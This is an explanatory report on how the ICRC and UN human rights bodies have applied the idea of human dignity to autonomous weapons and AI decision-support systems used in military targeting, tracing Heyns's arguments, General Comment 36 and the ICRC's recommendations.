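# ICRC and UN human rights positions on dignity in AI-assisted targeting

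## What AI targeting support does, and which bodies have spoken about it

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people predictions or recommendations. Armed forces use them for supply, planning and intelligence, and some also use them to propose people, buildings and objects to attack. A person then decides whether to approve the attack. In some reported cases, the best known of which come from Gaza, that person decided within seconds.

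The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, and several United Nations human rights bodies have been discussing the use of machines in killing for more than a decade. They began with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Much of that discussion concerned human dignity. The same bodies have since taken up decision-support systems, using some of the same vocabulary. It is unclear whether that vocabulary fits, because an argument about the absence of a human decision has to change before it applies to a process in which a human approves every target.

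### From sensor data to a strike

A *nomination* is a system's proposal of a person, building or object as a target. *Approval* is the human decision to allow an attack on a nominated target.

Suppose an army wants to find the couriers it believes an armed group uses to pass orders. It starts by collecting data. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* lists satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals as typical sources. These sources soon produce more data than analysts can review. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports that US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video by 2019. People went through such footage by hand until the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to automate the search.

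Software then looks for matches or assigns scores. Matching compares what a sensor picks up with a stored pattern, such as the outline of a missile launcher. Scoring ranks people by their likeness to known suspects. Skynet, a system of the US National Security Agency, reportedly scored people this way. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, it applied machine learning to records from Pakistan's mobile phone network and scored everyone on their travel, contacts and daily routines. Suspected couriers received high scores and civilians low ones. The scores informed drone strikes, though probably as one input among several. Because such scores measure resemblance, a journalist or cousin who meets the same people as a courier can also score high.

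The system then nominates a target by putting the suspected courier on a list or marking a place on a map, as the US military's Maven Smart System does with coloured boxes. Some systems only sort or rank potential targets, without recommending any. Even so, a ranking affects which potential targets a user sees and concentrates on, a point that *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) makes about software that prioritises targets.

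Approving a target involves several human decisions. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, in its November 2021 edition, divides targeting into six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment after a strike. A new name first enters a list of candidates. Analysts establish who the person is, where he is, what he does and why he is significant. Operations staff then validate the target by checking it against the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and international law, and by checking whether the sources behind it are accurate and credible. Lawyers and intelligence officers support the board that makes the validation decision. The commander then approves a prioritised list of validated targets, which amounts to a formal order to attack, and a commander with "target engagement authority" approves the engagement itself.

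So "a human approved it" can refer to at least three decisions, possibly made by different people on different days with different material. (NATO also uses "nomination" for a late step, when staff propose validated targets for the commander's list. Here it means only the software's proposal.) Most of the work comes earlier. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

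That process is deliberate targeting, which is for targets a force knows about in advance. Dynamic targeting is for those that appear too late or unexpectedly, usually within the current 24-hour period, and staff may have to finish development, validation and prioritisation in the time left. NATO has a further category, combat engagement, for cases too immediate for either.

Staff also choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. In NATO's sequence, they do this before the commander's final approval, so the commander can take the estimate into account. The ICRC notes that some states have computerised the estimate of civilian casualties and that commanders treat it as one source among others. However, if the nomination and the casualty estimate draw on the same faulty data, the estimate will not reveal that the nomination is faulty.

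The army may delay the attack until the courier reaches a particular place, and software can follow his phone and alert an operator when he arrives. After the strike, analysts assess its effect, sometimes with AI tools that identify damage in images. NATO also includes tracking civilian casualties in this phase. The next search for targets can then use records of the strike, including any mistakes in them. If the army records the dead man as a confirmed courier and nobody checks, the next round of scoring may use his data as an example of a courier's.

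### Where an autonomous weapon differs

Decision-support software can be used at almost every step of this process, while an autonomous weapon operates only near the end. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense the targeting cycle to four phases and place autonomous weapons in only one, mission execution. Autonomous weapons need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines among them.

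The two also differ in what the human decides. The user of an autonomous weapon decides in advance and in general terms, for example to attack any radar of a certain type in a certain area over the next two hours. The weapon turns that general decision into a particular attack. The user of a decision-support system is supposed to make the particular decision, such as to attack this man in this house now. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will therefore attack unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system's false nomination hurts nobody until a person accepts it and acts.

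*Decision support* is a broad label. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes between systems that process intelligence, systems that nominate targets, and autonomous weapons. This division is useful, but Skynet-style scoring doesn't fit neatly into it. The scores are intelligence at first, but once someone sets a cut-off, everyone who scores above it is nominated as a target.

The same equipment can also fall into either category, depending on its mode. In manual mode, the US Patriot air-defence system detects and selects a target, and an operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target on its own. Blanchard and Bruun see this as a reason to classify systems by how a force configures and commands them, not just by their hardware.

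Rapid approval weakens the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons, even when the system's mode does not change. Approval is rapid in this sense when it is given so quickly, or for so many targets, that little independent checking is possible. For example, an officer might accept every nomination above a given score without opening the file. The officer then decides only to trust the scores, and the system selects the particular targets, which is structurally very close to an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun describe decision-support systems used this way as "de facto" autonomous weapons. They attribute the problem to speed combined with automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information calls it into question.

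The two cases still differ because the officer could have refused, and an inquiry can ask why the officer did not. The worry is about cases where a quick final click is the only check. Under deliberate targeting, the click may come after weeks of work by analysts and lawyers, so its speed alone does not prove anything.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, contains three principles that bear on every attack:

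- **Distinction:** attackers may direct attacks only at military objectives, at fighters, and at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities.
- **Proportionality:** attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing means of attack that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

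"Feasible" here means practicable in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available, as NATO explains the term. Jessica Dorsey argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that an attacker must do everything that constant care and precautions require before and during the proportionality assessment. On that reading, an attacker cannot skip verification just because the expected casualty figure looks acceptable.

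A high score suggests that the courier's calls and journeys look like those of other couriers, but the legal question is what part he plays in the fighting. Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out these rules in detail, attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The treaty gives no figure at which doubt begins, so a human has to get from the score to the legal conclusion by some other means.

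International human rights law protects individuals against states in peace and war, including against arbitrary killing. In peacetime, broadly, police and soldiers may kill only when nothing less would stop an imminent threat to life. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right not to be arbitrarily killed continues to apply in hostilities, but that international humanitarian law then determines which killings are arbitrary. A battlefield killing that complies with humanitarian law will therefore usually comply with human rights law.

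Human rights law has a larger independent role in borderline cases. If the courier lives in a country where there is no armed conflict, the peacetime standard protects him, and being on a target list does not make it lawful to kill him. Human rights law also requires states to investigate potentially unlawful deaths. How far these duties apply to an army abroad is contested, and the United States and Israel have resisted applying their main civil rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, outside their own territory.

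### Who the bodies are and what their words weigh

The ICRC is legally an association under the Swiss Civil Code, as its *Our mandate and mission* states. But states gave it its mandate, through the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols and the statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. The ICRC's *About who we are* presents this as what distinguishes it from UN agencies and ordinary non-governmental organisations.

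The ICRC has no power to make law. In an account of its own role, the ICRC (2017) explained that states adopt treaties, while it prepares drafts and proposals for them. Its documents therefore both interpret existing law and recommend new rules. A state that disagrees with an interpretation needs a legal argument, but it can decline to adopt a recommended rule without one.

The UN side is more crowded, and the similar names do not help.

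| Body | Who they are | Weight of their texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Council | 47 states, which the General Assembly elects | Resolutions express the political view of the states that back them; they do not bind |
| Advisory Committee | 18 experts, whom the Council elects | Studies at the Council's request; the Council is free to ignore them |
| Special rapporteurs | Independent experts, whom the Council appoints | Each reports and advises on one subject or country and does not speak for the UN as a whole |
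| Human Rights Committee | 18 experts, whom the parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights elect | Authoritative readings of a binding treaty, though the readings themselves do not bind |
| High Commissioner for Human Rights | The UN's senior human rights official | Speaks for the UN human rights office; cannot bind states |
| Secretary-General | Head of the UN Secretariat | Personal appeals carry political weight; many reports only collect states' views |

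News coverage often fails to distinguish between these bodies. Special rapporteurs are part of the UN's special procedures, which Northeastern University School of Law's *Special Procedures* describes as independent experts who report and advise on human rights. They serve for at most six years, are not UN staff and receive no pay from the UN, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). A headline that attributes a rapporteur's statement to "the UN" therefore overstates its authority. The Human Rights Committee is separate from the Human Rights Council, despite the similar name, and draws its authority from a treaty that more than 170 states have joined. Of the UN bodies in the table, it comes closest to stating law.

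A public appeal signed by the Secretary-General expresses at least his own view. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) was also issued in his name, as a report, but it summarizes what states submitted, "without prejudice to their individual positions", so a sentence in it may reflect one government's view.

### Three meanings of dignity

The term "dignity" comes from human rights law and ethics, and the three principles of targeting law do not mention it. These bodies use it in their texts with at least three meanings.

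The oldest sense of dignity is equal worth. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 opens by calling all human beings "free and equal in dignity and rights", and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights derives its rights from the inherent dignity of the person. Dignity in this sense is the basis of every right. An unlawful strike on the courier offends it by violating his right to life, and the use of software adds no separate offence.

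Another use of "dignity" concerns how someone makes the decision to kill. Suppose the courier really is a fighter, the identification is correct and the weapon harms nobody else. The dignity objection claims that killing him by a machine's decision would still wrong him, because no person would have considered whether he should die and been able to decide that he should not. This objection does not depend on error, so better sensors would not resolve it.

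The remaining use is a complaint about being treated as a data point, and it starts earlier, at the scoring stage. The system represents the man as a set of calls, contacts and movements, and the army acts on that representation. Human approval does not necessarily resolve this. An officer might deliberate for an hour but have only the score and the phone records behind it to consider. That officer's decision goes some way towards meeting the objection about how people decide to kill, but everyone involved is still treating the man as a data point.

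The documents do not always specify which sense of "dignity" applies. The ICRC, for instance, refers to decisions that pose risks to people's "life, liberty, and dignity", where "dignity" could have any of the three senses.

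## The dignity objection to autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, brought the dignity objection to the UN Human Rights Council while he was a UN special rapporteur. In April 2013 he asked states to halt work on autonomous weapon systems, which he called lethal autonomous robotics, in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). The Human Rights Committee and the ICRC later took positions on the same weapons and cited him, but neither adopted his whole argument. All three defined the problem in ways that mostly leave out targets a person approves.

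### Heyns's 2013 report

In 2013, governments that could build autonomous weapons said they had no plans to use them. Heyns was not reassured, because armed forces had first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance, and had armed them once the advantage became clear. He wanted states to act before vested interests made control impossible.

Much of his report concerns whether the weapons could comply with the law. He doubted that sensors and software could tell a fighter from a civilian when the difference lies in how people behave, or recognise a soldier trying to surrender. He also doubted that a program could weigh civilian harm against military advantage, since a target's value changes during a conflict. If a weapon killed the wrong people, it was unclear whether the programmer, manufacturer or commander should answer for it.

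He conceded that robots do not act out of revenge or panic, and that they do not rape. A frightened soldier may shoot a stranger who might be a fighter, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. If robots complied with the law better than soldiers do, there might even be an obligation to use them. Objections based on performance could therefore cease to apply one day.

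Heyns also wrote that even if robots could comply with the law and would save lives on average, it would still be an open question whether it is "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill and when. He called this an "overriding consideration" because if letting machines decide is wrong, technical competence cannot make it right. The question applies to enemy fighters as well as civilians, since it concerns who makes the decision.

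Heyns gave several reasons for thinking it might be wrong to let machines decide to kill. Most legal and moral codes assume that humans make that decision, and the Hague Convention of 1907 requires combatants to have a person in command. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued that the law of armed conflict implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, which nobody may delegate to an automated process. On that view, every death a machine decides on is arbitrary and violates the right to life. Heyns added that somebody has to take moral responsibility for each life lost. As evidence that this matters, he pointed to the leaders who had directed two world wars and afterwards founded the United Nations. Soldiers can also show mercy that no rule requires, which a machine calibrated to the legal minimum never does.

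These reasons differ in strength. The historical one, for instance, is about political leaders, who would still decide whether to go to war if robots did the fighting.

In 2013, Heyns wrote that autonomous weapons might "denigrate the value of life itself" and compared them to a mechanised pesticide, but he did not use the word "dignity".

In 2013 Heyns mainly recommended a moratorium, under which each state would stop testing, producing, assembling, transferring, acquiring, deploying and using autonomous weapons until there was an international framework for them. He also asked for a panel of experts to report within a year. This remedy is milder than his argument seems to require, because a framework would not help if the weapons were inherently wrong. But he had only asked states whether they were, and had not yet answered the question himself.

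When he presented the report to the Human Rights Council, he contrasted the new weapons with drones. *UN expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots*, a notice of his statement from the child-rights network CRIN, quotes him as saying that drones "still have a 'human in the loop'" who decides to use lethal force, whereas the robots' own computers decide whom to target. By that contrast, the objection does not cover someone killed by a drone operator, even if software picked that person out.

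Heyns's report listed Taranis, a British prototype drone, among existing systems with some autonomy. Taranis could search for, identify and locate enemies by itself, but could attack them only with authorisation from mission command. Heyns also discussed weapons that a person supervises and can override. He warned that this power may be meaningless, because the machine decides in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind the decision. In that case, people are "de facto out of the loop", and he would treat the weapon as fully autonomous.

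An officer who approves nominations in seconds, without opening the file, has much the same two problems. The important difference is that no attack follows until the officer acts. Heyns did not discuss this case.

### The right to a dignified life

Four years later, when he was no longer special rapporteur, Heyns (2017) separated the question "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. He now answered no to the second, however good the machines became. He also named the value at stake, arguing that the right to life protects a dignified life and not just biological survival.

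The legal basis for treating dignity as a separate right is firmest in Africa. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives every individual a right to respect for their dignity, and the African Commission, which oversees the Charter, reads the right to life as a right to a dignified life. By Heyns's own account, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions dignity only in passing, and the European Convention on Human Rights does not recognise it as a right. A government outside Africa could therefore agree that dignity matters and still deny that it is a separate right that a weapon can violate.

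Heyns did not number the steps of his argument, but it comes to five premises and a conclusion:

1. A person whom the law of armed conflict allows an attacker to kill still has a right to dignity.
2. Dignity entitles each person to treatment as a separate and irreplaceable individual, and never as a mere object.
3. An attacker who kills someone respects this only if a human being has considered the particular case, could have decided to spare the person, and takes responsibility for the death.
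4. A machine can do none of this, because it has no morality, is not mortal and does not understand what it means to take a life.
5. The people who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon do not do it either, because they decide in advance and in the abstract, without knowing the circumstances in which the weapon will kill.

According to the dignity objection, a fully autonomous weapon that kills a person violates that person's dignity, even if the person is a lawful target and was correctly identified.

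Premises 3 and 5 are the most open to dispute. Heyns supported premise 5 by analogy with mandatory death penalty laws, which require judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Human rights lawyers widely regard such laws as violations of the right to life because judges cannot consider whether a particular defendant should die. Heyns compared the programmer of an autonomous weapon to the legislature that passes such a law. He also cited a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down, partly on the grounds of the dignity of the people on board. Heyns thought the law was wrong partly because legislators had decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that a category of people could die.

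The analogies show that courts sometimes object to deciding in advance who will die, but these analogies come from criminal punishment and a case about innocent passengers. In war, as Heyns acknowledged, commanders may target whole categories of people by their status or conduct, without finding that a particular individual poses an immediate threat.

Premise 3 depends on the possibility of restraint. Until now, Heyns wrote, force in war has had to be legal, and a human being has also had to think it warranted in the particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second requirement. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came across a badly damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

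Heyns called the Stigler case extraordinary and admitted that most people under attack have no real chance to appeal to anybody's humanity. The courier from the earlier example, asleep in a house when a missile arrives, can plead with neither a pilot nor a program. In the courier's case, premise 3 can only be about what goes on in the attacker's mind. Heyns replied that the chance of mercy, however small, has never been completely absent, and that people need to be able to hope for it.

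He also addressed the objection that it makes no difference to a dead man whether a human or a machine released the missile. He suggested that knowing one might die this way affects one's dignity while alive. He added that how a life ends affects what the whole life means, as the end of a story affects the story. The first reply shifts the harm from the man who dies to everyone who might, and it depends on their feelings. The second does not, but it needs a further reason why being killed by a machine is worse than being killed by a missile that a stranger launched from far away.

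The article also considers the dignity of the people on whose behalf the weapon kills. Heyns took dignity to include being a moral agent, who makes choices and answers for them. A society that hands over its killing to autonomous weapons gives up some of that agency. This argument does not depend on what the target knows or feels.

Heyns expected the hardest challenge to the dignity objection to come from weapons that spare civilians whom human soldiers would have killed. He thought people could still refuse such weapons in the name of human rights, because human rights law forbids torture even where it might save lives, and it limits mass surveillance to protect privacy. He added that machines would still make mistakes, possibly with nobody to answer for them, so the choice is not simply between lives and dignity. Someone who thinks the extra civilian deaths are the graver wrong will not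 accept this argument, and philosophers have criticised the objection on other grounds.

Premise 3 requires that, somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, someone take the time to apply his or her mind and "sign off" on the conclusion that force is really necessary in this case. It does not require a separate deliberation before every shot. Heyns connected this with "meaningful human control", a standard that the British organisation Article 36 had proposed. He thought control could be meaningful even if people only programmed the weapon and could override it, provided that the power to override was real and events did not move too fast for a human decision.

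Heyns gave the example of a senior enemy commander in a building that also contains civilians. An army could flatten the building, or it could send in a weapon, programmed to strike soon after deployment, that finds and attacks only the commander. Heyns thought using the weapon this way might count as meaningful control, partly because a human had identified the specific target. He still worried that armies would misuse the same weapon in less clear cases, which might justify banning it altogether.

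Heyns saw no dignity objection to using a weapon under meaningful human control, and thought there might even be an obligation to use it. Similarly, he thought judges can and should use computers to inform their decisions, as long as they make the value judgements themselves. So the objection does not apply when an officer gives serious thought to a nominated target, but it is less clear whether it applies when the officer approves the target in ten seconds.

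In its 2015 general comment on the right to life, the African Commission called for meaningful human control over machine autonomy "in the selection of human targets or the use of force". Heyns quotes this wording, which is broader than his own. Because of the "or", the requirement arguably covers software that only nominates people as targets, even when a soldier makes the final decision and fires.

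### General comment 36

The UN Human Rights Committee addressed autonomous weapons in 2018 in *General comment No. 36*, its revised interpretation of the right to life under article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The discussion takes up part of one of the document's seventy paragraphs. The Committee wrote that developing autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raises difficult legal and ethical questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop them and put them into operation "unless it has been established" that their use would comply with article 6 and other applicable international law.

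The Committee does not use the word "dignity" in that paragraph. Elsewhere in the comment, it writes of a right to enjoy a life with dignity, of terminally ill people who wish to die with dignity, and of the natural environment on which a dignified life depends. These passages concern the conditions in which people live and die, not the way an attacker decides to kill.

In a footnote to its paragraph on autonomous weapons, the UN Human Rights Committee cites Heyns's call for a moratorium. But a state could satisfy the paragraph's "unless" condition by proving that its weapon obeys the law, whereas the dignity objection applies even to a weapon that obeys the law perfectly.

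A lawyer could try to bring the dignity objection in through article 6. The Committee defines arbitrary killing broadly, so that injustice, inappropriateness or a lack of due process can make a killing arbitrary even if domestic law authorises it. Perhaps a killing that no human has considered is arbitrary in this sense, as Asaro and Heyns thought. But in the same comment the Committee also says that lethal force consistent with international humanitarian law is "in general, not arbitrary". The words "in general" allow for exceptions, but the Committee does not say there that a machine's decision would be one, so it would take a further ruling to establish that.

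The paragraph does not cover decision-support software either, if the officer who approves the target supplies the compassion and judgement that the machine lacks. Two other duties in the comment are broader. When states acquire or adopt any weapon, means or method of warfare, they must always consider its impact on the right to life. They should also, in general, disclose their criteria for attacking people, including how they identify fighters. If an army puts everyone above a certain score on a target list, the score is part of how it identifies fighters, so the Committee's request for disclosure would cover it whether or not an officer approves each name.

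### The ICRC's ethics paper

The ICRC first drew public attention to autonomous weapons in 2011 and has called for limits on them since 2015. The full title of *Autonomous weapons*, its 2016 statement to states meeting in Geneva, calls decisions to kill and destroy "a human responsibility". The statement covered weapons that can select and attack targets "without human intervention", which excluded any weapon whose targets a person approves.

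In August 2017 the ICRC held a two-day meeting with outside experts, including philosophers, computer scientists and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) came out of that meeting. Its central question is whether it is acceptable to replace human decisions to use force with computer-controlled processes, even if the results are legal.

In law, the dignity objection relies on the Martens Clause, which has been part of the law of war since 1899. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience protect civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers. The ICRC acknowledged that some regard the clause as a binding test that a weapon can fail, while others regard it as an ethical guideline.

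The first of the paper's three ethical arguments concerns human agency. A person's intention must connect directly to what the weapon eventually does, and it is not enough that humans built, deployed and activated it. On this argument, the user of an autonomous weapon chooses only the type of target, the area and the period, and so does not apply an intention to each specific attack.

The second part is moral responsibility, where the paper distinguishes an explanation from a justification. If an autonomous weapon kills a group of soldiers, the army can explain that they matched the target description. But it may be unable to justify attacking them in those circumstances, because nobody considered whether to do so. A human who saw the same match could still have decided to hold fire. The ICRC therefore did not think it was enough to make a commander legally responsible for whatever the weapon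 does.

The third part is dignity, which the ICRC described as a matter of *how* people are killed, including the process of deciding to kill them. It quoted a presentation in which Heyns said that machines reduce people to "zeros and ones". The ICRC was more cautious than Heyns and mostly reported the dignity argument as one that others make, with phrases such as "it is argued". It also made dignity depend on human agency. On this argument, a human who still exercises agency acknowledges the target's humanity, while machines that have effectively taken over the decision undermine the target's dignity.

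The ICRC's account makes it hard to object that an army has treated a person as a data point. An officer who thinks for an hour, with only a score and some phone records as evidence, is exercising agency, and on the ICRC's account that does much to respect the target's dignity. When the ICRC defined the human control it wanted, it asked for control that preserves agency and upholds moral responsibility, and did not mention dignity separately.

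The paper also reviews opinion surveys as possible evidence of the public conscience. In a 2017 poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 percent supported them. In an earlier study, 81 percent rejected autonomous weapons but only 53 percent rejected remote-controlled drones. These figures alone are weak evidence of concern about dignity, since people may expect autonomous weapons to hit more civilians. A 2017 survey of the American public and of staff at the Dutch defence ministry is more useful because it compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same consequences. Disrespect for human dignity was still one of the main objections, and military and civilian respondents were about equally concerned. However, the ministry's staff rated the two kinds of weapon as equally fair. The ICRC warned against equating public opinion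 with the public conscience.

In a 2018 passage on machine learning, the ICRC had already observed that AI systems can raise ethical and legal questions even when they serve only as "decision aids" for targeting. It was especially concerned about cases where nobody checks the output against other information before authorising an attack, because over-reliance on an algorithm "would diminish the meaning of the consequent human decision". It also described a "moral buffer", which lets an operator shift responsibility onto a machine that seems to have authority.

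But the definitions still excluded such systems. The ICRC mentioned "sentry" guns that can identify people on their own but, as far as it knew, still needed a human to authorise each attack remotely. It did not count them as autonomous weapons in use. It was most concerned about machines that start an attack themselves, and even there it concluded only that the ethical concerns, taken together, were "perhaps precluding" autonomous weapons that target people.

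### The rules the ICRC wants

By May 2021 the "perhaps" was gone. The ICRC (2021) recommended that states adopt new, legally binding rules, having previously left open whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. Its proposals are:

- a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that apply force against people, whether by design or in the way a force uses them;
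- for all other autonomous weapons, a combination of restrictions:
  - on the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks;
  - on how long the weapon operates, over how large an area and on what scale, which would include the number of engagements, so that a person can exercise judgement over each specific attack;
  - on the situation, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
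  - on how people and the weapon interact, so that someone can supervise it effectively and step in or switch it off in time.

Of the ICRC's recommendations, the ban on targeting people comes closest to the dignity objection, though none of them contains the word "dignity". The ICRC based the ban on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" and on the protection of civilians and of fighters who are out of action because they are wounded, captured or surrendering. The ban is more practical than a rule about dignity, because inspectors and courts can more easily establish whether a weapon targets people than whether it disrespects them. It would also require few changes from armed forces at first, because the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons then in use against people apart from landmines. Most existing systems shot at targets such as incoming missiles, radars and vehicles.

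The ICRC also disputed the argument that autonomous weapons might follow the law better than humans do. It replied that machines do not apply the law, so the proper comparison is between humans who attack targets they have chosen and humans who use a weapon against targets they have not specifically chosen. It concluded that autonomous weapons make targeting less precise, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit, and when and where. That conclusion follows if precision means carrying out a specific decision, but it does not show that such weapons would kill more civilians, which also depends on how good the sensors are and how well people choose targets.

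The proposed rules apply only to autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's test for these is whether a person chooses the specific target. If an officer examines the courier's file and decides to attack him, a person has chosen the target, so none of the rules apply. Even the ban on unpredictable systems does not apply if the officer has no idea why the software nominated the courier.

The test is harder to apply if the officer approves forty names at once, or accepts whatever appears on the screen. The ICRC did not say how much thought turns an approval into a choice. It did recognise that many remote-controlled systems can already identify, track or select targets, and that a software upgrade, "or even just a change of doctrine", would be enough to let them attack on their own. It also included networks in which identification software triggers a separate weapon among the systems that could become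 autonomous weapons. On paper, such a network is still outside the definition if a person stands between the software and the weapon, even if that person approves everything.

### The joint appeals

In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called on states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and conclude it by 2026. Their proposals resembled the ICRC's in prohibiting weapons with unpredictable effects and restricting the targets, place, duration and scale of the rest. They called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross" and said international law should prohibit machines that can take lives "without human involvement".

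"Without human involvement" is the narrowest formula in these texts. Heyns required someone to take the time and think, and the ICRC's test requires someone to choose the specific target, but a person can be involved while doing much less. An officer who clicks "approve" on a name he has not read is involved, and so is the technician who switches the system on. Read literally, the phrase would exclude even many autonomous weapons. The two leaders surely did not mean that, since they also demanded human control over decisions about life and death. But a government that wants to keep its targeting software out of the discussion can point to the phrase and say that a human is always involved.

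The ICRC's president and the Secretary-General issued another joint appeal in August 2026, this time warning of a "moral red line". They had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty, and the parties to the CCW were due to review their work on autonomous weapons in November.

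## The ICRC's requirements for AI decision-support systems

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but for decision-support systems it has so far offered sixteen preliminary recommendations, annexed to the submission it sent the UN Secretary-General on 11 April 2025. It developed them over six years through a position paper, two reports that drew on outside experts, and a long report on the state of humanitarian law. During that time, it made the rule against relying only on a machine's output stricter, weakened the request for time to deliberate, and added the word "dignity" to the central principle without explanation.

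### From weapons to decisions

The ICRC began extending its position to decision-support systems in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019). It divided military uses of AI into robotic systems (including weapons), cyber and information warfare, and decision-making, which it considered perhaps the broadest use. It treated decision support as a continuation of intelligence work. The software analyses large data sets and gives people "advice" about whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long, or even how to use nuclear weapons.

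The ICRC asked armed forces to preserve human judgement in decisions with serious consequences for people's lives, especially where lives are at risk and specific rules of international humanitarian law apply. Its legal reason is that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind people, who have to judge the particular case and cannot transfer that responsibility to software. The ICRC therefore concluded that both weapons and decision-support systems must be designed and used in ways that enable combatants to make these judgements.

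The ICRC's ethical case for human agency, including its appeal to dignity, had been about autonomous weapons and was harder to extend to decision-support systems. In 2019 the ICRC wrote only that such considerations "may have broader applicability" to other military uses of AI. It cited technology companies for support, including Google, which had written that people may fairly see fully delegating a criminal verdict to a machine as an affront to human dignity. But that example concerns full delegation, and an officer who is shown a system's score is supposed to delegate only part of the decision.

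The same paper describes an increasing "personalization of warfare", in which systems combine a person's communications, social media, biometric data and other records to determine who he is and whether he can be targeted. This is very close to the complaint about treating people as data points. The ICRC then listed the harms that misuse of surveillance technology could do to civilians, including wrongful targeting, arrest, identity theft and the fear of being watched. It did not say that the practice might also wrong someone who suffers none of these harms.

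In 2021 the ICRC published an updated version of its 2019 paper in its journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*. In 2019 it had written that algorithmic analyses could lead to worse decisions and violations of the law, and in 2021 it wrote that *over-reliance* on them could. This small revision moved some of the blame from the software to its users, where most of the later recommendations also place it. At the end of the updated paper, the ICRC says that its approach to autonomous weapons, based on human control, "would also be pertinent" to decision support for targeting and detention.

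### What the experts found and what the ICRC concluded

In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023), an ICRC military adviser and a legal adviser, observed that AI systems that support human decisions had received less attention than other military uses of AI. They examined two of the advertised benefits of these systems, less civilian harm and a faster tempo. By then the ICRC was also consulting outside experts, and in 2024 it published the results in two reports.

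The ICRC produced a consultation report with the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law and human rights. According to the ICRC's *AI in Military Decision Making*, the two institutions brought together legal, military and technical experts over two years. The ICRC later cited the report's finding that automation bias is especially strong under pressure and stress, which are normal in war.

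The other was the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which contains two documents. The first is six pages of the ICRC's own observations. The second, which is longer, is a study that the ICRC commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. The study carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the ICRC's views, but some critics and supporters quote it as ICRC policy.

Holland Michel's most important finding is that complex systems can merge separate steps. Suppose one analyst used to identify the courier, another estimated where he would be, and a third proposed a weapon. A complex system can combine all three steps into a single plan, which a person then approves or rejects as a whole. That person is really deciding whether to trust the system, and this is harder to judge the more roles the system has absorbed. Holland Michel also reported estimates that searching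 for and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours, and seconds instead of minutes. In one older experiment, a planning tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes.

Holland Michel concluded that as decision-support systems become more complex, users may be willing to scrutinise an output but unable to do so, because they can't see the uncertainties and assumptions inside it. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same figures. A user can check that answer by hand, but can't do the same with a program that has learned from examples what a missile looks like. Holland Michel based this forecast on interviews and published material, and did not measure how officers behave. Some of the interviews date from late 2021, when machine learning had hardly entered the systems closest to the use of force.

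In its observations, the ICRC said that technical indicators "can never substitute" for the judgements the law requires of people, such as whether someone is a lawful target. It gave the example of a system that predicts with 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. The 85 percent is evidence about the vehicle, and someone still has to decide whether that evidence is enough to justify an attack. The ICRC urged the most caution about tools that, like this one, recommend actions or make predictions. It asked for measures to ensure that users can understand and challenge an output and have enough time to deliberate.

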